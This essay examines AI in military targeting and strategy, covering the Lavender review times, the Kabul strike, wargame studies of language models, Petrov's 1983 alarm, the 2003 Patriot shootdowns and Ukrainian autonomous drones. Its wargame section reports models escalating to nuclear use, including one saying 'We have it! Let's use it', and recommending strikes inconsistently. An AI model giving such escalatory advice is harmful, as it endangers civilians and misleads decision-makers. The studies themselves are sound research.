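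Neither Israel's reply nor the officers' testimony shows how carefully people reviewed the targets. An officer could follow a rule that someone must approve each strike and still spend only 20 seconds on the approval. The six officers can describe what they saw but cannot establish how often it happened across the army. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later investigation by The Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

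That explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the officers. Suppose commanders decide that soldiers may attack anyone with a score above 80. The commanders then make the important decision when they choose 80, and the officer who handles a particular name has little to decide beyond whether the score is high enough. He may take 20 seconds because his superiors have asked for nothing more. This would be a policy of accepting errors rather than automation bias, and training him to be more sceptical of computers would not change it.

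No one has verified how long the typical review took, what checks came before it, how the army measured the 10 per cent error rate, or how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. The error rate is particularly hard to interpret because it could cover only people with no connection to an armed group, or also people with a loose connection whom the law still protected as civilians. Timestamped records of approvals and refusals would answer some of these questions.

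The Israeli experiments and the testimony about Lavender seem to conflict, but they describe different situations. Participants in an experiment can consider one strike at a time, and nobody rewards them for approving it. The officers in Gaza had long lists, and some were grieving for people killed on 7 October. One of them said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Soldiers may well be wary of AI and still approve its recommendations when their workload, orders and anger all push them to.

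### People also make mistakes without AI

Defenders of AI targeting can reply that people also kill the wrong targets without AI. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American personnel followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing an attack and had loaded the car with explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had loaded containers of water. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The US Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence to fit existing beliefs, along with poor communication.

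The people watching Ahmadi had eight hours rather than 20 seconds and still made a mistake, so more time doesn't guarantee a good decision. They lacked information that would have cast doubt on their theory, such as his employer's name. A database search or phone call might have supplied it, but software that had learned to flag suspicious movements could equally have reinforced their mistake.

The case is a good reason not to treat human judgement as the safe alternative, but it doesn't show that AI would have done better. To compare them fairly, researchers would need a set of targets whose true nature they know, assigned at random to teams with and without the software. The teams would need equal time and staff, and the set should include outdated records, decoys and threats that the software misses. Researchers would then count the harmless targets each team attacked and the real threats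 it let go.

The test should also include the software working alone. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. If that happened here, adding a human reviewer might reduce accuracy, though an army could still want one for moral or legal reasons.

The comparison must also account for the number of strikes. Suppose a staff without AI approves 100 strikes and gets 4 per cent wrong, while a staff with AI approves 400 in the same time and gets 2 per cent wrong. The software has halved the error rate, but eight strikes are mistaken instead of four. Whether this is better depends partly on what the additional 300 strikes achieved.

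Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany worry about this increase even if every target is lawful. The law of war lets an army attack enemy forces but doesn't oblige it to attack every lawful target, and in the past armies lacked the capacity to find them all. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An officer who reviews these one at a time may make a defensible decision about each, but perhaps nobody ever decided that destruction on this scale was justified. Shereshevsky calls this argument theoretical and says it is an open question whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without AI.

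### What makes a review real

A *second source* gives the reviewer evidence that the software did not use. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recommends corroborating an AI identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. But phone signals are not a second source for a system like Lavender, which already relied on them.

Reviewers also need to see how old the data is. A label beside a building reading "Last image: 2018" would prompt more questions than a file with no date, and it takes a second to read. But the date is useful only if the reviewer can send the file back. An officer who sees that an image is eight years old but must still decide within 45 seconds has no way to fix the problem.

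*Showing the reasons* for a recommendation has the most direct experimental support of the conditions here. In the Israeli study, fuller information removed participants' preference for human sources. According to its abstract, explanations also encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the algorithm's recommendations. That is promising, but a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional targets are correct, and an explanation based on a wrong record can make a wrong target more convincing.

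Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best-designed explanations of AI output made users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. A useful screen might therefore ask the officer to name what he sees in the image before it shows the software's label. Wood and Rebera raise a more basic problem: even the developers of large machine-learning systems often can't trace how an input led to an output. They put more faith in training soldiers' judgement and character than in technical explanations.

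Auditing refusals would show whether officers can reject targets in practice. If an officer approves 1,000 targets in a row, either the list was very accurate or he wasn't checking it. An auditor could test this by adding 20 files with known errors to the queue during an exercise. If the officer catches 16, his review is stopping most of the errors, but if he catches none, it is a formality. Auditors should also examine refusals that turned out to be mistaken, since an officer could otherwise protect himself by rejecting every difficult case. Commanders would have to treat a justified refusal as good work, even when it delays a strike.

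*Deeper checks for riskier targets* would help with the time budget. An officer with 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each if he treats them all alike. Suppose 64 are military vehicles in open country, and he spends 20 seconds on each. He then has 145 seconds for each of the other 16, enough for the basic check of a building described earlier. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource that people can use up on routine cases, which is another reason for this approach. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest a stricter version, in which an army could carry out AI-assisted strikes with collateral harm only if the target is high-value.

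The experiments described here don't directly compare staffs with and without second sources, dates, audits or deeper checks, so the support for these four measures comes mainly from reasoning and past mistakes. The cadet study offers some indirect support for telling reviewers how reliable their information is, since cadets relied more on an extensively tested adviser.

If software sorts targets by risk using its existing records, a school that still has a military label will go into the pile for quick approval. The sorting has to use facts that don't depend on the label, such as whether the building is in a town, how many people live nearby and when someone last looked at it.

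## Why should strategic decisions stay with people?

An officer who reviews targets makes tactical decisions, such as which launcher to strike next. The officer works within strategic decisions that other people have already made, such as whether to go to war and what the country hopes to gain. Widening or ending a war and using nuclear weapons are also strategic decisions.

Strategic decisions are harder to hand to software than tactical ones, partly because software has few precedents to learn from. An army at war may find hundreds of launchers in a month, while a government may face the choice of going to war once in a generation. The adversary also has more ways to respond. A launcher crew can hide or drive away, but a government under attack can bring in an ally, close a strait or offer talks. People on the same side may also disagree about aims. Officers who all want a launcher destroyed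 can still argue over whether a ceasefire along the present front would count as success. Finally, a government that regrets starting a war cannot end it unless the enemy also stops, whereas a commander who learns that a strike hit the wrong building can halt the next one.

### Cheaper prediction and the need for judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) makes an economic argument for the importance of people, which the pair had outlined in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, so it covers recognising a launcher in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, including which goals to pursue, which harms to avoid, and how much harm to accept for the sake of a goal.

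Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to make good data and clear judgement more valuable, just as a fall in the price of bread leads people to buy more bread and want more butter.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a better prediction doesn't settle a decision. Suppose software estimates a 70 per cent chance that a neighbour massing troops on the border is about to invade. A pre-emptive strike would save 10,000 lives if the invasion is coming, and would start an unnecessary war costing 40,000 lives if it isn't. On average, striking saves 7,000 lives (70 per cent of 10,000) and costs 12,000 (30 per cent of 40,000), so the government should wait. If the unnecessary war would cost only 20,000 lives, the average cost drops to 6,000, and the same prediction favours striking. In general, if *p* is the probability of an invasion, *B* the benefit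 of striking when it is coming and *C* the cost of striking when it isn't, a strike is worthwhile only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Software can improve the estimate of *p* and help forecast the deaths that go into *B* and *C*. But no data can show whether a government should value enemy soldiers' lives as much as those of its own soldiers, or how many deaths it should accept to keep an ally's trust.

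People can sometimes settle such questions in advance, as a navy does when it lets Aegis fire by itself, and one judgement then covers every incoming missile. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect automation to work best where data is plentiful and the aims are easy to define. They sort military tasks like this:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Aims easy to define | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when it causes targeting errors |
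| Aims hard to define | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

The scheme fits several cases well. Delivering ammunition has a clear aim, and an army with good stock records can measure whether software does the job better. The strike in Minab belongs in the top right, because the planners had a clear aim but bad data.

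The decision to end a war should stay with people. Software might estimate how each possible ceasefire line would affect casualties, trade and the enemy's ability to attack again, but the government would still have to decide how much territory to give up for fewer deaths. Its own ministers, voters and allies would probably disagree about that.

However, the scheme does not sort decisions by rank. Goldfarb and Lindsay use General Charles Krulak's phrase "the strategic corporal" for a junior soldier whose choices can have political consequences for a whole war. They expect AI to make this more common by extending what junior personnel can do, so reserving strategic judgement for generals is not enough to protect it.

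Armed forces that need more judgement also may not pay for it. The Pentagon cut most of its civilian-harm specialists even as software sped up targeting. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is therefore more useful as a warning that armed forces will need more judgement than as a forecast that they will fund it.

Large language models complicate the distinction because they can write recommendations that weigh aims against each other, much as an adviser would. If nobody in government has decided how much each aim should count, the model's training or incidental details of the question will determine it. Researchers have tested how stable such recommendations are.

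### What data cannot reveal about an enemy

CSET calls the uncertainty about an enemy's next move irreducible, and it applies to political leaders as well as field commanders. An enemy leader may not have made up his mind and may be waiting to see what the other side does. If so, a forecast that leads to a new deployment can change the decision it was meant to predict.

Secrets add to the problem. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders didn't know that Soviet forces on the island already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. A program trained on all the US government's files would have lacked this information too, and it might have underestimated the danger of an invasion.

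History provides little evidence about how likely a crisis between great powers is to end in nuclear use. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) points out that there are only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and no case of their use in such a crisis. Suppose historians agreed on 20 comparable crises, all of which ended without nuclear use. Even if the risk had been 14 per cent each time, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 20. The record would therefore be compatible with a risk close to zero and, barely, with one of 14 per cent. These risks imply very different policies, and training a larger model on the same 20 crises wouldn't show which figure was right.

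This uncertainty limits people as much as software, so it is not evidence that people predict better. But when nobody can calculate the risks, someone must still decide which to run, and citizens can hold a leader responsible for that decision. A leader can also reduce the danger without a better forecast, for example by telephoning the other side or choosing a step that leaves both governments time to reconsider.

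### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the first widely cited test of language models in this role. Eight copies of the same model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs each. They scored escalation, the move towards more severe pressure or violence, from −2 for a conciliatory action to 60 for a nuclear one.

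All five models escalated at first, even in the scenario that began without a conflict, and escalation jumped suddenly in some runs in ways the researchers couldn't predict. In that neutral scenario, 0.21 per cent of the actions GPT-3.5 chose were nuclear, an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulated fortnight. GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, once with the justification "We have it! Let's use it."

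The previous study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT models with 214 national-security experts, who played in 48 teams. The simulated crisis involved an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, players had to respond after an AI-enabled American weapon killed Chinese militia by mistake.

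GPT-3.5 matched the rate at which the experts chose an action for 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The results are more mixed than Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

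Two other results bear more directly on judgement. When the briefing included the president's priorities (protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation, in that order), GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels than when it received no priorities. Applying those priorities requires deciding how much risk of war the first one can justify, and the judgement implicit in the model's choices was far from obvious. The simulated teams also kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony" in their discussions, and they behaved much the same whether the researchers described their members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

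Payne used three models that are now old, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games between two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

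At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply before time ran out and won 75 per cent.

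All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, but a random accident turned it into the largest possible attack. Payne included such accidents to imitate technical failures and misunderstandings. In one of these two cases, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

The rules encouraged much of this behaviour. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Continued escalation could therefore help a model win, but a real government would also have to consider deaths among its own citizens. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the other scenario details.

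Wording alone can have a large effect on models' decisions. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played a crisis over Greenland, and the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent when the researchers framed the scenario around coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied the language instead. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

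*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. Each model answered many versions of the scenarios, five times per version, for a total of about 380,000 answers across all models. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

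The answers were the same across all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, although nothing had changed except the order of the options. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Models also recommended a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account.

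### What a game can reveal about a real government

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and together they show how much the result depends on the test.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Win a long contest between nuclear powers | 17% of games |
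| Payne, with a deadline | Win before time runs out | Every game |
| Touchent | Win a board game against an opponent who cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers |

The rows measure different things, since a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers one. No figure in this table is the probability that GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear use to a real government. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected to win, made a launch the winning move and did not mention civilians. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios did not make winning the goal.

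A real cabinet could also do things that most of these tests left out, such as consult allies, send a private message, ask for another satellite pass or wait a day. Ministers argue, resign and worry about their families, and officials may delay an order they think is mad. None of the studies tested whether a model's advice changed what human decision-makers did. Human wargames share some of these weaknesses.

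The findings about instability carry over to real operations better than the percentages do. If a model gives different answers to an identical question in a simple test, a staff has no reason to assume it will be steadier when reports are contradictory and a tired officer writes the question. A good test result is less informative than a bad one, because the model may behave differently under conditions the test omitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

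### Nuclear command and the 1983 false alarm

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for human control because a single mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. The standard example is a false alarm in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite warning system when it reported the launch of one American missile, and then four more. Although the system rated the warning as highly reliable, Petrov told his superiors it was a malfunction.

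Petrov had reasons to doubt the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

Petrov succeeded because he used evidence that the warning system did not use. A programmer could have given the software a rule that five missiles are unlikely to be a first strike, but nobody had thought to do so. Judgements are difficult to settle in advance because people have to foresee the case.

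Petrov's job was to report, and others would have decided whether to retaliate, though the story is often told as if the decision were his alone. We therefore cannot know whether a different report would have led to war. One success also doesn't show how often people get such decisions right. Another officer might have trusted the screen, and Petrov himself might have dismissed a real attack.

Governments have nevertheless adopted the principle. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that had made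 some commitment of this kind: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea.

These promises are hard to check because neither the American review nor the Lima statement lets foreign inspectors examine the software in a command centre. Both are political declarations, which a later government can abandon without breaking a treaty. The count of seven records what governments have said, but not whether their present leaders would say the same or how they define control.

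The definition matters because a person may have very little time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting it, checking the warning and reaching the president use up part of that time. If the president has only a few minutes left and sees only the software's assessment, a narrow promise of human control would still be met, but the president would be in much the same position as an officer with 45 seconds per target.

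### Leaders make mistakes too

People who make strategic decisions get tired, want to look strong and listen to advisers who agree with them. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that much research in political psychology describes obstacles to clear judgement. Leaders often mistake an opponent's defensive preparations for plans to attack, and their response frightens the opponent. Rivera and colleagues cite the argument that AI may be less emotional than people, though they don't assume this is an advantage. Fear, for example, may have helped prevent nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

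Software could help leaders test a plan. In the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, many of President Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike, but he settled on a naval blockade after further argument. A leader who lacks independent advisers might benefit from a program that lists the assumptions behind a plan and how each could be wrong. Such a program would be available at any hour and, unlike an adviser, would have no career at stake.

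The simulations offer some support. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as plans for a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real nuclear attack. Gemini then predicted only another threat and lost, but a human reader could have made good use of its warning.

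A model may be more useful for raising objections than for recommending a course of action, because following a false recommendation can lead to war, while the staff lose only some time on a false objection. But a critic can also push a leader toward a worse decision, for example by warning a cautious one that restraint looks weak. Models in Payne's games made that argument repeatedly. A fair trial would give some experienced teams a model as critic and others a human critic, then compare which dangers each team noticed and what it decided. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this, because the people and the models played separately.

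### How advice can steer the choice

Even if a leader makes the final decision, whoever prepares the options strongly influences it. Suppose a president asks how to respond to the sinking of a ship, and the software lists a strike on one port, strikes on three ports, or no response. Striking one port looks moderate. If the list had included a blockade or a demand for compensation, the same strike would have looked more extreme.

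Jensen and colleagues found a small example of how a fixed list of options can hide the answer a model would otherwise give. They repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, where the original choices were to cooperate or not, models chose the extra option in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. The main test could record such answers only as cooperation or non-cooperation.

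The person who writes the prompt also influences the recommendation, perhaps without knowing it. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points. In Touchent's test, instructing Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, although the prompt was already in English. A minister reading the final recommendation would not see how the prompt's wording had affected it.

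Asking a model the same question several times can expose some of its unreliability. If it recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, staff who ask once have a 40 per cent chance of receiving that recommendation and won't know that the model usually gives a different one. Repeating the question, reordering the options and reporting disagreements would take little time for most strategic decisions. But five consistent answers can all be wrong, so agreement between runs does not independently confirm a recommendation.

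A staff can keep more control by writing its own options before it consults the software, and by recording which ones the software added or dropped. The leader should also see who chose the goals and the assumptions behind the forecasts. Rivera and colleagues warn that decision-makers who come to rely on an agent's advice may carry it out with little deliberation, which in effect leaves the agent in charge. A busy government could reach that point without deciding to hand over control if it stopped asking anyone else for options.

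## How do limits on autonomy work, and what do they cost?

Operating limits matter most when nobody can decide in the moment, such as when ten missiles approach a ship together or jamming cuts a drone's radio link. Limits also have drawbacks. A weapon that turns back at a boundary will sometimes let a real target escape, and one that waits for approval may act too late.

### Seven kinds of limit

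An army that sends a drone to hunt rocket launchers along a stretch of front can restrict it in seven ways.

| Limit | Example | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Rocket launchers only | Recognition software | A fuel lorry looks like a launcher |
| Area | A square of ten kilometres by ten | A position check before the warhead arms | Jamming gives the drone a false position |
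| Time | One hour after launch | A clock that disarms the warhead, or a small battery | Civilians arrive within the hour |
| Number of engagements | One attack, then new permission | A counter, or the number of warheads on board | The one attack hits the wrong object |
| Approval | A person confirms each target | A software lock that opens on the pilot's signal | The pilot has no time to look |
| Default when contact is lost | Turn back or land | A program on board | The default allows an attack to go ahead |
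| Means to abort | The pilot can call off a dive | A radio link | The link is down, or only seconds remain |

A limit enforced by a clock or a counter is dependable because it works whether or not the software recognises what is in the camera image. A limit on target type depends entirely on recognition. If the limit allows attacks only on launchers and the software labels a fuel lorry as a launcher, the limit permits an attack on the lorry.

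Limits on where a drone may operate depend on its navigation. Over a flight of 200 kilometres, a heading error of three degrees puts a drone about ten kilometres off course. An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says complete autonomy is risky because a system error during a flight of that length could make the drone a threat to civilians or its own side.

Limits are more effective in combination. A drone limited to one warhead, one hour of operation and one area of empty countryside can make at most one mistake, and probably not in a town. But 500 such drones can make 500 mistakes, so these limits protect people only if the army takes the whole fleet into account.

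Because jamming is so common in Ukraine, what a drone does by default when it loses contact with its pilot matters especially there. If it turns back, people keep full control, but the enemy can stop an attack by switching on a jammer. If it carries on to a target the pilot has already marked, the attack still follows a person's choice. If it searches for a new target, nobody has seen what it will hit.

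An army can impose most of these limits through orders, software or hardware. Orders are the easiest to waive in an emergency, which can be useful or disastrous. Hardware limits are the hardest to waive. For example, a drone with one warhead can attack only once, whatever its orders.

### Why tests have to match the limits

If the limits allow a weapon to attack launchers by day and by night, in summer and in winter snow, testers have to try it in all of those conditions, because domain shift makes trials on summer mornings a poor guide to a winter night. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than 1 per cent of the time, they need about 300 trials without an error. The same assurance for each of the four combinations of light and season takes about 1,200. If the commander gives up night and winter attacks, about 300 are enough, so narrower limits reduce the testing a weapon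 needs as well as making it safer to use.

Testers should run an AI system on the same computer it will use in flight. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Testers also need people who try to deceive the system. Steckler recalls US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

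Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that armed forces write their rules for a fixed piece of equipment, but a software update a week later can greatly expand what it does. Tests of the old version may then no longer support the limits.

Wood and Rebera object that if nobody can see how a system reaches its output, users may not know what mistakes it could make, and so cannot write limits to prevent them. This objection is strong against limits that target a particular error, such as "do not attack fuel lorries", but weaker against limits on area, time and number. For example, if a weapon is confined to a stretch of sea that really is empty, it can make an unforeseen mistake without hurting anyone.

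A system that leaves its tested conditions should stop or hand control to a person, but it first has to detect that it has left them. The system's own confidence is a bad signal, as the Air Force found with its experimental missile-recognition program. Altitude, camera angle, light and position are better signals because a drone can measure them separately. Waymo's civilian self-driving cars offer a partial model. Steckler notes that they keep to validated roads and still call on remote staff in difficult situations.

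Handing control to a person works only if they have time to understand what is happening. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had by then worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warns in *Patriot Wars* that operators who have been watching a machine are slow to notice trouble and slow to take control again. A drone can circle while its pilot studies the picture, but an air-defence system with 30 seconds left has no similar way to wait, and if it stops, the missile gets through.

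### Ten missiles and 67 seconds

A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar at 20 kilometres reaches the ship in about 67 seconds. If ten arrive together and an officer takes 10 seconds to approve the response to each, approving all ten takes 100 seconds, so the officer will have approved only six by the time the missiles hit.

The true number is lower because interceptors also need time to fly. If the ship must launch at least 20 seconds before impact, the officer has about 47 seconds, enough for four approvals.

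The navy could try to make individual approval workable before giving it up. Three officers working in parallel could approve all ten responses in 40 seconds. A radar aircraft that detected the missiles at 40 kilometres would give one officer time for eleven approvals. Neither measure alone would be enough against thirty missiles.

The alternative is a rule that the commander sets before the attack. For example, the ship may fire by itself at an object if:

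- it approaches from the open sea, within a given sector;
- it flies faster than 280 metres a second and is heading for the ship;
- it is outside the corridor reserved for friendly aircraft and has not answered an electronic identification signal;
- less than 30 minutes have passed since the commander gave permission, and the ship has fired fewer than 12 interceptors.

The commander has decided which class of object the ship may shoot at, and the machine applies that decision to each missile in a fraction of a second. This is real human control if the commander knows what else may fly through the sector and can withdraw the permission, but it is limited because nobody will check individual objects for anything odd.

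Each condition needs checking against things the commander does not want to hit. Airliners cruise at roughly 250 metres a second, so the speed condition should exclude them. It won't exclude a fast-flying friendly fighter, which has to rely on the corridor and the identification signal. Protection of this kind failed in Iraq in 2003.

### Automatic modes and the Patriot shootings of 2003

Aegis warships and Patriot batteries have automatic modes that the crew can select. Hawley explains that Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while its automatic mode keeps a human only "on the loop", meaning the system fires unless the crew intervenes. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

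The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system would be used only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and its automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

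When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley says the Army returned from the war overconfident, relied on the mode more, and used less experienced crews with less training.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft in late March and early April. The first was a British Tornado, whose crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Nathan White, also died, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports.

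The battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for vital communications equipment and was working without its network, according to FlightGlobal. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a newly trained crew fired in self-defence.

Commanders then limited the system by having batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving it in automatic mode, apparently so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found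 the F/A-18 instead.

The new limit failed because one action both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. Separate controls would have let the officer prepare the launchers without releasing them. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts that they knew they had fired at an aircraft, and being able to abort is of little use to people who believe the target is real.

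After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get this authorisation before a ballistic missile arrives, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Within about two weeks, commanders had replaced a limit that failed to stop a mistaken launch. The new limit could have stopped necessary launches too, but luckily no more missiles came.

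The Defense Science Board identified three main weaknesses:

- The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Batteries received little information from other air-defence systems.
- The largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties against nine engagements of enemy missiles.

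The roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one error per million observations, one or two shootdowns would not be surprising. A test of a few hundred passes by friendly aircraft would almost certainly have missed such a rare error.

Crews also had an understandable reason to fire. According to slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to stop a missile might kill thousands, while a mistaken launch would kill fewer than ten. If the death tolls are 1,000 and 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1 per cent. But a battery that followed this rule could shoot down dozens of friendly aircraft for each missile it stopped, and no air force would fly near it. A commander who sets a limit has to estimate how many mistakes it will allow over a whole campaign, which a crew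 facing one track on a screen cannot do.

The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that crews need ways to intervene, but he doubts that people can watch a reliable machine for hours and then react correctly. One general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley therefore puts more emphasis on long training with difficult cases. The Army added such cases and further checks on engagements, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

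### Ukrainian drones that finish an attack without a signal

Ukraine's drone pilots often lose the signal just before impact. *Terminal guidance* lets a drone continue to a target that a person has already selected. The pilot marks the target on the video feed, and software then tracks it from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course, even if the Russians jam the link. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, relaying an August 2026 report by Business Insider, quotes a former drone operator who says that every system then in the field kept significant human involvement.

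The longer a drone flies unsupervised, the more can change after the pilot's decision. The TFL-1 module, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, steers a small drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine. At 25 metres a second, that takes 16 to 20 seconds. A civilian car could still drive up to the target in that time, but the pilot's judgement is only seconds old. On a longer flight, having a person choose the target gives less protection.

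Armies now use the technology widely. Trench Art dates its large-scale use on short-range Ukrainian drones to 2025 and on longer-range strike drones to 2026. It is also cheap. Steckler prices The Fourth Law's modules at $300 per drone, and UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives a lower price in its title.

The best-known claim about results comes from a March 2025 CSIS report, which Steckler cites. It found that AI assistance raised the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If the shares were 15 and 75 per cent, a unit with AI assistance would need about a fifth as many drones to get the same number to their targets. But Steckler adds that strike precision remains low, and the figures don't measure whether pilots chose the right targets.

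RBC-Ukraine, relaying Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches of TFL-1 all hit. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system with a true hit rate of 74 per cent would hit ten times out of ten about one time in twenty. Some improvement is very likely, since jamming cuts links and a drone that can do without one should reach its target more often. The size of that improvement in combat is much less certain without a published comparison using similar drones, pilots and jamming.

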